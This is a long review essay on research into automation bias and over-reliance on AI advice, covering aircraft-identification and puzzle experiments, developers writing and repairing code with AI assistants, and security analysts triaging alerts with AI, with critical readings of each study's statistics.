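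The evidence on reasoning ability is less consistent. People who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence followed wrong advice much less in Study 1, but scores did not predict whether people followed it in Study 2. In Study 1, people who enjoy effortful thinking solved more puzzles when the AI was wrong, but they were not reliably less likely to follow its advice once they had asked for it. Some of this may have little to do with AI, since people who reason well would choose the tempting wrong answers less often even without AI advice.

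In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would be more balanced. They tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, they received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either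 completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The background score combined familiarity, experience and factual knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so the 16% estimate depends on a small group.

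The curve supports the prediction about switching, but it doesn't measure over-reliance, because the percentages combine right and wrong advice and include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more errors, rejected more good advice, or needed less help. One result suggests that knowledge improved people's choices. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of correct decisions among relevant decisions about AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

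People who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. People with above-average trust in AI switched considerably more often when told that the AI had been extensively tested, but the description of its testing had little effect on people with low trust.

### West Point cadets and the public

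Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the only ones these estimates cover, the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

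These rates probably include rounds in which people had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder, but they suggest that the gap between the two groups may be wider than the published rates imply.

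Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still undergoing testing. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the two groups differed in many other ways:

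- The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had become widely known.
- The public came from nine countries and the cadets attended a single American academy.
- 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.
- 59% of the cadets had a scientific or technical education, compared with 36% of the public.
- Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

The difference in practice scores is another possible explanation. With two possible answers, a score of 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and adjustment can't remove unmeasured differences, such as those that result from who applies to a military academy and whom it admits.

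Background in AI did not predict which cadets followed wrong advice once the model accounted for the other factors, so the model also gives no direct support to the idea that knowing about AI protected them. The model could have missed a rise-and-fall pattern like the one in the earlier study, because it tested only for a steady increase or decrease. To find out whether training works, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and test everyone afterwards.

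### Experts doing their own work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) argues that many experiments exaggerate automation bias because they test the wrong people on the wrong tasks. Among the studies it covers on AI systems that explain their recommendations, nine found automation bias and four did not.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used crowd workers, whom researchers pay online for short tasks, and asked them questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the counts are approximate. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing tasks from their own field.

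Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so Ziadeh and Knoche think that many of them accept the AI's answer to save effort. This fits Study 3, in which people overrode wrong advice twice as often when they had money at stake and received feedback. If Ziadeh and Knoche are right, the rates from puzzle and trivia experiments overstate how often developers follow wrong advice when reviewing code that their own company will run.

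The pattern could have other causes, though. The experts differed from the crowd workers in knowledge, motivation and familiarity with the task, so the comparison does not show which of these protected them. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. Experts are also harder to recruit than crowd workers, so studies of experts may have fewer participants and be more likely to miss a real effect.

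However, in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were right much less often when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They still did much better in those cases than inexperienced readers.

The difficulty of a case may matter as much as who judges it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people often ignore the AI when the answer is obvious and rely on it when the evidence conflicts or is incomplete. A security analyst may need no help with an alert about known ransomware, but may well ask the AI about an unusual login that could be innocent or malicious. An average follow rate across mostly easy alerts would hide how much the analyst defers on the difficult ones.

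### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The gap between 79.8% in Study 1 and 18.2% for the public in the aircraft experiment looks enormous. Most of it disappears when the figures count similar things:

| Experiment | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | AI's wrong answers adopted, out of puzzles on which people consulted it | 79.8% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | AI's wrong answers adopted after consulting it, out of all puzzles on which it was set to be wrong | about 42% |
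| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Net loss of right answers, out of all puzzles on which it was set to be wrong | about 14% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switches to the AI's wrong answer, out of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | The same | 8.3% |

The third and fourth rows are the most comparable, because both count right answers that people gave up because of the AI. Their figures are similar, but the tasks, the participants and the AI's supposed abilities differ, so people may not be equally deferential in both settings.

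Letting people choose whether to consult the AI lowers the share of all cases in which they follow wrong advice, because some never see it. It can also raise the share among those who do ask, who tend to trust AI more and may already be unsure of the answer. A developer who pastes a function into a chatbot has chosen to consult it, as people could in Shaw and Nave's experiments. An analyst whose screen shows an AI verdict beside every alert has no such choice, so a rate measured only among people who asked would be a poor estimate of how often the analyst will follow wrong advice.

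Some of the difference between the two sets of experiments probably comes from when people saw the advice. People who answer before seeing it, as in the aircraft experiments, have a position to defend, while people who see it first may never form one. Nobody has run the puzzles and the aircraft task in both orders with the same participants.

There is little evidence on how often people follow wrong AI advice when the stakes are high. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as decisions grew more important. In the aircraft experiments, however, the danger was imaginary, and in Study 3 the direct payment for each right answer was 20 cents. Someone who could lose their job over a breach might check much more carefully, or might follow the AI because that decision would be easier to defend afterwards.

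These rates also cover only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission, because people could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. In the puzzles, too, the assistant always gave an answer. A code reviewer also has to find flaws the AI didn't mention, and could miss them even after rejecting all of its false warnings.

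## Developers who judge and repair code with AI help

Running an AI's code shows developers whether it works, but rarely whether an attacker could abuse it. A login function can accept every correct password and reject every wrong one, yet store users' passwords in a form that a thief can read.

Most researchers have studied this by giving only some developers an AI assistant, then inspecting all the code and asking the developers how secure they think their own code is. This design measures the effect of having access to an AI, but it doesn't measure how often developers follow wrong advice, because the researchers don't control when the AI is wrong.

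### Two early experiments that disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, two hours for a set of short programming tasks. A random 33 could query Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code, and 14 could not. Both groups could search the web. The table shows how many answers to the five tasks that the researchers analysed had no security mistakes, whether or not the code fully worked:

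| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the first four tasks, Codex often wrote code that worked but lacked a safeguard. For the database task, it tended to paste the user's input straight into the database command. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command where the program expects a name. One participant tested Codex's message-signing code and submitted it when it passed, but the tests checked only whether the code worked.

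Perry and colleagues conclude that people with AI wrote significantly less secure code, but their statistics are less decisive. After they pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, AI users had about half the odds of writing a secure answer (p = 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). When they corrected for multiple tests, the adjusted difference was not significant on any single task. The paper also gives two figures for vulnerable database code in the group without AI, 7% in the text and 21% in the full breakdown. The figure for AI users was 36%, and chance could easily explain the gap between 36% and 21% in groups this small.

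On all five tasks, AI users rated their own answers as more secure than participants without AI rated theirs, even though AI users did worse on four of the tasks. Among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, those with AI rated its security 3.5 on average and those without AI rated it 2.0, but only two people were in the group without AI. On the folder task, AI users with secure answers trusted the AI much less than those with insecure answers (1.5 compared with 4.0), but only four AI users had secure answers. Their distrust may have made them check the AI's output, or they may have lost trust after spotting a mistake.

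*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between code written with and without AI help. The study gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, where programmers manage memory themselves and a small mistake can let an attacker take control. A randomly chosen group received suggestions from a weaker Codex model. That group's rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher than that of the students without AI. Among AI users, 63% of the bugs were in code they wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. These shares do not show which source was riskier, because that depends on how much of the code came from each.

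Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task, so the two experiments agree where they overlap, though possibly for different reasons. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, Codex often answered in the wrong language and nobody copied its C output directly, so it had little chance to cause harm.

Other differences could explain the rest of the disagreement:

- **Type of mistake.** Four of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing about a particular safeguard, which a developer could miss by accepting an answer that lacked it. The C program depended on careful bookkeeping. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, notes that people make many errors in C with or without AI, which can hide a difference between groups.
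- **Tool.** Perry and colleagues' participants requested answers and copied them over. The students in the other experiment accepted or rejected suggestions inside their editor.
- **Time.** Two weeks leave more room for second thoughts than two hours for a whole set of tasks.

Neither experiment varied these features separately. Sandoval says the answer could be the opposite for a website, where injection and login flaws are the main danger.

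### A larger experiment with free and paid AI

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, tested website code. They hired developers through a freelancing platform to build a site where users register, log in and manage a list of links, and told all of them to pay attention to security. The analysis covers 159 people in three equal groups, who used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The researchers checked the 138 working sites for five weaknesses:

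| Sites with the weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in visitors' browsers) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Request forgery (another site triggers actions in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average checks passed, out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

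AI users did slightly better on average, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The largest improvements were in password storage and SQL injection. Gemini made almost no difference to protection against request forgery, which only four participants mentioned trying to prevent.

Jost and colleagues found that more experienced developers wrote more secure code, a statistically significant result, but their numbers do not establish their conclusion that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. In their model, about five more years of experience went with 23% higher odds of passing a check (one passage of the paper gives 43%, but the full results give 23%). Using paid Gemini rather than no AI went with 54% higher odds, about as much as ten more years of experience. Both estimates are imprecise. The one for Gemini loses significance after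 correction for multiple comparisons, but this difference in significance does not show that experience matters more. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, so experienced developers may have differed in other ways.

The paid version of Gemini was not significantly better than the free one. However, 12 of the 53 people with the free version failed to produce a working site, compared with 3 of the 53 with the paid version. Leaving these people out could distort the comparison in either direction.

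People without a security background seemed to gain the most. Without AI, they passed about as many checks on average as people with one (1.80 compared with 1.81). With paid Gemini, they passed 2.68, while people with a security background passed 2.00. These subgroups are small, and the paper has no record of what people asked Gemini. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they knew too little to tell whether it was insecure. Another knew how to store passwords and noticed that Gemini's first answers left them readable. The first participant was more exposed to Gemini's errors, but may still have ended up with better code than they would have written alone.

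Jost and colleagues also cite an experiment by Asare and colleagues in which 25 people solved two programming problems. On the harder problem, they wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, than without it. On the easier one, they did about equally well with or without it.

### When someone asks for security

A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled value that nobody can easily turn back into the password. It should also add a salt, random data that makes identical passwords look different. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, studied whether developers do this without a reminder. In 2023, they brought 21 computer science students into a laboratory to write the part of a website that registers users. Random groups received different instructions:

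| Instruction | Students | Working solutions | Hashed the passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an AI tool | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Store passwords securely | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The group with both instructions did best, but these numbers reflect students' ability to finish as well as the security of their code. Seven of the eight students with working solutions hashed the passwords, so most of the others may have failed because they could not get the program to run.

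Screen recordings show that ChatGPT advised one student to use bcrypt, a strong hashing method. The student could not install the library it needed and asked for a way to hash a password without one. ChatGPT then gave a weaker method with no salt, and the student pasted it in and scored 2 out of 7 for security. Another student got an answer recommending bcrypt and several other changes, and made all of them except bcrypt. This was under-reliance, since the advice was good. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI on security, but only two checked every piece of code before using it.

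In 2024, Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 80 freelance developers in four groups of 20. Those who submitted unprotected passwords were asked to store them securely and could try again.

| Instruction | Unprotected at first | First score, out of 7 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
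| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Of the 40 developers who were not asked for security, 32 left passwords unprotected at first, compared with 9 of the 40 who were asked. Telling developers to use AI did not improve their average first scores, which were lower than without that instruction, though not significantly.

Yardim and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI improves security when people also receive security instructions. In the group that was asked for security and told to use AI, the 13 people who used AI averaged 4.6 and the seven who did not averaged 0.9. But those seven had already disregarded the instruction to use AI, so they may have been less careful in general. Among people who were asked only for security and could choose whether to use AI, the averages were much closer: 4.2 with AI and 3.7 without.

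The paper also credits AI for its participants' better scores compared with those in a similar study from before ChatGPT. However, in the group without instructions, three of the four people who protected passwords on the first attempt reported using no AI. Differences between the samples, or wider knowledge of good practice, could explain the improvement.

Developers seldom ask an AI assistant about security, even when they know it matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and one without. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to obtain a user's permission to read their Gmail account. The researchers told the developers that they would assess security, yet only two deliberately asked Copilot about it. One received sensible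 advice about storing credentials but stopped working without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that would accept a forged server certificate, which Copilot corrected when the developer asked it to check again.

Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated encryption standard. But it never mentioned three flaws that appeared in every Gmail solution the researchers analysed, so a developer who relied on its review would have missed all three.

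### Reviewing and repairing vulnerable code

There is less evidence about reviewing existing code than about writing new code. Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Secure Coding*, observed 18 industry developers, most with more than ten years of experience, at a workshop on secure coding. The developers first looked for vulnerabilities in prepared code and wrote comments on what they found. Only then could they chat with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, revise their comments and repair the code.

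The researchers could analyse 28 submissions from 13 people. Most of the chats began with messages such as "Have I found all vulnerabilities?" or "Find all vulnerabilities". Amburi and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, because people expected the AI to know about every flaw. The question is reasonable, since the developers had already searched the code and were asking for a second opinion. The danger is that developers might treat a "yes" as proof and stop searching, so that flaws the AI missed become their own errors of omission. The paper does not report how often this happened.

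The paper also does not report how many flaws people found before and after the chat, and the study had no group without AI. The claim that AI helped developers catch subtle problems therefore rests on their opinions. Twelve of the 18 agreed that LLMs improve vulnerability detection, and half described their attitude as "trust but verify".

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study of ordinary code review at a Swedish company, also reports mostly opinions. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten employees, mostly software engineers, review one code change with an AI summary at the start and another with an AI that answered only when asked. The employees generally preferred the summary, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers included the on-request version partly because earlier work suggested that reviewers can overlook problems outside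 the lines an AI highlights, but they did not measure whether this happened.

A patch can leave a flaw in place even if it passes an obvious test, which is whether the program still works and the known attack now fails. Suppose a website lets visitors download files, and an attacker can reach private ones by putting "../", which means "go up one folder", in the file name. A developer adds a line that deletes "../" from every name, and the known attack fails. But an attacker can type "....//" instead, which becomes "../" after the deletion.

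Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call such a patch a "fake fix". At the University of Trento, they designed an experiment to find out whether AI makes fake fixes more common. Participants receive vulnerable Python programs without being told what or where the flaw is. They can run a set of visible tests as often as they like. When they submit a patch, the system also runs hidden "Ghost Tests", which try other ways of exploiting the same flaw. The scoring uses two yes-or-no results:

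- F = 1 if the patch passes the visible tests of normal function
- S = 1 if it passes every security test, visible and hidden

A real repair has F = 1 and S = 1, and a fake fix has F = 1 and S = 0. This definition of a fake fix is slightly broader than usual because it includes a patch that keeps the program working but fails a visible security test. Even a patch that passes every test may have a weakness that the hidden tests do not cover.

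Each participant repairs two programs with AI and two without, and the groups swap programs so that differences in difficulty balance out. The researchers expected AI to make people faster but to produce more fake fixes. In a pilot with eight PhD students using GPT-4o-mini, the second prediction did not hold:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attempted | 16 | 16 |
| Program still worked | 8 | 9 |
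| Passed all security tests | 8 | 7 |
| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |
| Average time, with a 20-minute limit | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pilot is far too small to settle the question. Even if AI made no difference, both of the two fake fixes among the 32 attempts would fall in the group without AI about a quarter of the time. Several participants also said they understood little about the vulnerabilities and trusted the AI's output without much checking, so they may have been lucky that its patches worked. The paper describes a planned main experiment with 60 freelance developers and a 30-minute limit, and leaves the original hypothesis unchanged.

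Biolo and colleagues also summarise two experiments that deal more directly with bad advice. In one, Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an obsolete hashing method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped people from relying too much on its advice. In the other, 17 professional developers tried an AI tool on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems, so rejecting most of its advice would have been sensible.

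### Worse code or misplaced confidence

Misplaced confidence is the firmer of the two findings, but the evidence that AI causes it is weak. None of the solutions that Mousavi and colleagues checked was fully secure. Based on their published percentages, 31 of 44 developers believed they had solved the task securely with Copilot, and the same number believed it without Copilot. Fewer developers called their own code insecure with Copilot (3, compared with 8 without), but the researchers found no significant effect.

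Jost and colleagues found the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, developers rated the security of their websites at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the average site failed about three of the five checks. In the study by Yardim and colleagues, six freelancers declined to correct unprotected passwords. Most of them believed the passwords were already safe, and several had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Four of the six reported using no AI.

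Only Perry and colleagues found that AI users did worse than others while being clearly more confident. Their experiment is also the main one behind the claim that AI makes developers write less secure code, but later experiments did not repeat that result. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, AI users did slightly better, if anything. Mousavi and colleagues found similar flaws with and without Copilot, although a task that everyone fails cannot show whether AI makes failure more likely.

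The finding about code quality is also likely to become outdated sooner than the finding about developers' beliefs. Codex is several generations old, and even the newer assistants in these studies are well behind current models. A better model can include the safeguards that Codex left out. Developers' belief that working code is secure depends less on the model, since many developers in these experiments believed this about code they had written without AI.

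## Security analysts who triage alerts with AI help

Unlike a developer, who can check a function by attacking it, an analyst in a security operations center (SOC) has to work out from traces whether an attack has already happened, often within minutes and with many more alerts waiting.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an employee's account logs in from Hamburg at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. Nobody can travel that fast, so the monitoring software raises an "impossible traveller" alert. The employee may have switched on a VPN, which can make a connection appear to come from another country, or a thief may be using their password.

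An AI assistant gathers the login records, writes a summary, gives a verdict and ranks the alert against the others in the queue. A junior analyst reads the summary and either closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague, who investigates further and may lock the account.

An analyst who locks an account because the AI wrongly reported a stolen password makes an error of commission. An error of omission can occur when the AI ranks a real attack so low that nobody opens the alert, or when it labels the attack harmless and the analyst closes the alert without looking further. It can also occur when the AI's summary leaves out the decisive detail, such as a new rule that forwards the employee's email to an outside address.

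*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries an LLM wrote without an analyst's help often left out critical details or got facts wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that when AI systems missed attacks, this was strongly associated with a failure to retrieve all the evidence. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary cannot see the evidence it didn't retrieve.

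An employee who is wrongly locked out phones the help desk, so the analyst soon learns of the mistake. Feedback on a missed attack comes late or never, as it does with vulnerable code. The wrongly closed alert leaves the queue, and even if someone discovers the intruder months later, an investigator has to trace the break-in back to that alert.

Only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large organisation were linked to real attacks, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). An analyst who handled a random 50 of those alerts a day would see a real attack about once in 200 working days.

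Analysts without AI take shortcuts too. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face constant false alarms skim by severity, suppress whole categories of alert and rely too much on their tools' severity scores. Few SOCs have time to investigate every alert carefully, so AI help should be compared with these habits.

### What practitioners worry about

Analysts seem to use LLMs mostly to understand evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises Singh and colleagues' study of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help interpreting technical records and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

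In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees that already uses an LLM to triage impossible-traveller alerts. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom worked in security operations centres (SOCs) and had used LLMs. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses.

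In sessions that averaged 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses of LLMs, drew an ideal workflow and argued against their own design. They then rated five risks: over-reliance, hallucination (the invention of false information), bias, leaks of sensitive data, and declining model performance over time. In almost all the interviews, they rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could cause analysts to miss attacks. They attributed over-reliance to inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. A few admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output.

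In earlier studies of security operations centers, the main complaint was false alarms. One security chief described the change to Thurner and colleagues as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That could bring back the earlier problem, since false alarms exhaust the people who check them. For example, one manager's LLM kept reporting the company's nightly backups as possible data theft.

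Another participant suggested that an LLM could compare each alert with past ones and recommend what analysts did before. If an analyst had wrongly closed an earlier alert, the LLM would then recommend closing similar ones.

Despite these worries, many participants were eager to adopt LLMs, saying that competitors were doing so and that defenders had to keep up with attackers. Nearly all of them recommended giving the model access to the organisation's own records to reduce errors, but only one had done it.

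These interviews show what practitioners fear, but they do not measure how often analysts over-rely on AI. The researchers chose the five risks and defined over-reliance as "excessive" dependence, which may have encouraged high ratings. Participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who may have been more interested in LLMs than their colleagues were.

### Microsoft's trials of its security assistant

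The best evidence that AI helps analysts comes from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave 147 security professionals and 149 novices the same simulated attacks to analyse. A random half of each group could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

| | Professionals, with AI | Professionals, no AI | Novices, with AI | Novices, no AI |
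|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score, out of 15 | 9.74 | 9.07 | 9.67 | 7.15 |
| Key facts in a written summary, out of 15 | 6.95 | 4.67 | 10.61 | 5.89 |

Novices with Copilot scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice questions than professionals without it. Edelman and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for accuracy, Copilot made professionals 23% faster and novices 26% faster. But professionals with Copilot were 26% slower on one short task, choosing how to respond to the attack, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

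Almost all of the professionals' gain in accuracy came from one of the three multiple-choice tasks, in which they explained what an attacker's script did. The trial probably overstates Copilot's benefit somewhat, because the tasks closely matched Copilot's features and the professionals had to work without their usual tools.

The summary scores are weaker evidence. Participants could paste in Copilot's summary, and an LLM counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Nobody told the LLM to look for unsupported claims, so a summary could contain false details without losing marks for content. Professionals also included fewer key facts than novices, both with and without Copilot, which suggests that the count does not measure expertise very well.

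Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only about 5 minutes sooner than those without it. The measured difference was smaller partly because many people without Copilot gave up early.

Evidence from real workplaces is consistent with this. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found that organisations using the company's assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster. But other differences between organisations may explain some of the improvement.

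The 2024 trial did not test what analysts do when the AI is wrong. Its average scores include the effect of any mistakes Copilot made, but the researchers planted none and did not report results for wrong answers separately.

### When the AI's verdict is deliberately wrong

A later Microsoft trial did deliberately give analysts some wrong AI verdicts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside security analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. Each analyst judged 25 emails and could examine each message, its links and its attachments.

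One group worked without AI, and a second saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and could read its explanation. The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and gave them plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent labeled harmless and one harmless email that it labeled malicious. Bono told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, which matched its accuracy in the queue.

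| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' error | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI says malicious | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, AI says harmless | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI says malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, AI says harmless | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

False reassurance nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack (p = 0.001), but false accusations made no clear difference (p = 0.57). Liu and Gao found the same asymmetry when LLMs took advice from a tool.

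However, the AI's reassurance was usually right and prevented many false alarms. The following table applies Bono's error rates to 20 emails that the agent labels harmless, one of which is malicious. The last column uses the trial's scoring, in which a malicious email was worth four points and a harmless one was worth one.

| How the 20 emails are judged | False alarms | Attacks missed | Points, out of 23 |
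|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 6.7 | 0.17 | 15.7 |
| Analysts who see the AI's verdict | 2.7 | 0.46 | 18.5 |
| Accepting every verdict | 0 | 1 | 19.0 |

Under the trial's scoring, analysts would have done slightly better by accepting every "not malicious" verdict, so by that standard they did not over-rely on the agent. But if a missed attack is worse than about 5 false alarms, analysts who see the verdict do better than they would by accepting every such verdict. If it is worse than about 14, analysts do better on these emails without the AI.

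If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes, 14 of them waste about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Many missed phishing emails do no harm, but one that leads to a break-in can do far more harm than 14 false alarms, so each organisation has to estimate the average harm for itself. If the agent were more accurate, with only one in 200 of its "not malicious" verdicts wrong, and analysts behaved the same way, its help would be worthwhile until a missed attack did as much harm as about 144 false alarms.

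Part of the 29-point rise in missed attacks may come from the order of the emails rather than the agent's verdict. Analysts with AI first saw the emails that the agent called malicious, then a long run that it called harmless. A third group saw the emails in this order without mention of AI, but Bono does not report how often that group missed the planted email. The errors were planted on emails that the real agent had judged correctly, and unaided analysts caught 83% of those emails. An AI's real mistakes may involve emails that fool people as well, in which case removing the AI would help less.

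Microsoft's product automatically closes emails that the agent calls harmless, without showing them to analysts. Bono argues that the results support this design because analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict tend to agree with it anyway. But 54% of those analysts caught the planted attack, which the product would have closed.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes automatic closure and an agent that makes no mistakes. About 83% of the gain comes from skipping emails the agent labels harmless. If the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails and 20% of all emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

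At that 80% level, analysts and agent together catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone. Adjusting for experience shrinks the gap to 4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.50). Bono concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection, but that p-value implies a margin of error of more than ±10 points, so the trial cannot rule out a substantial loss.

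### Why the savings depend on less human work

Casoria and colleagues modelled when an LLM pays for itself in a SOC. Let E be the probability that the model's answer is right and η ("eta") the share of the usual time that an analyst still spends when it is right, including time spent checking. When the answer is wrong, the analyst redoes the whole task and loses an extra share of time, β ("beta"), on the failed attempt:

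time with AI / time without AI = E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

The most accurate model in the simulation is right 92% of the time. In the main case, η and β are both 0.75, which gives 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83, a saving of 17% in analysts' time. If analysts could recognise every wrong answer immediately, β would be zero and the saving would rise to 23%. If right answers also needed no human time, η would be zero too and the saving would rise to 92%.

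Automation matters much more to profit than easier error detection does. In Casoria and colleagues' main case, the best models are reliably profitable only if setting them up costs less than about 10% of what the security operations centre spends on analysts' work. Recognising errors immediately raises that limit to 20%, while full automation raises it to 80–90%. Most of the other arrangements they tested lose money.

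But η includes the time analysts spend checking, so reducing it to zero also removes the checks. In the model, someone still catches and corrects every wrong answer. Casoria and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate separately how many undetected errors a fully automated SOC could afford. An average US breach costs $10.22 million, so one extra breach every seven years would wipe out the savings.

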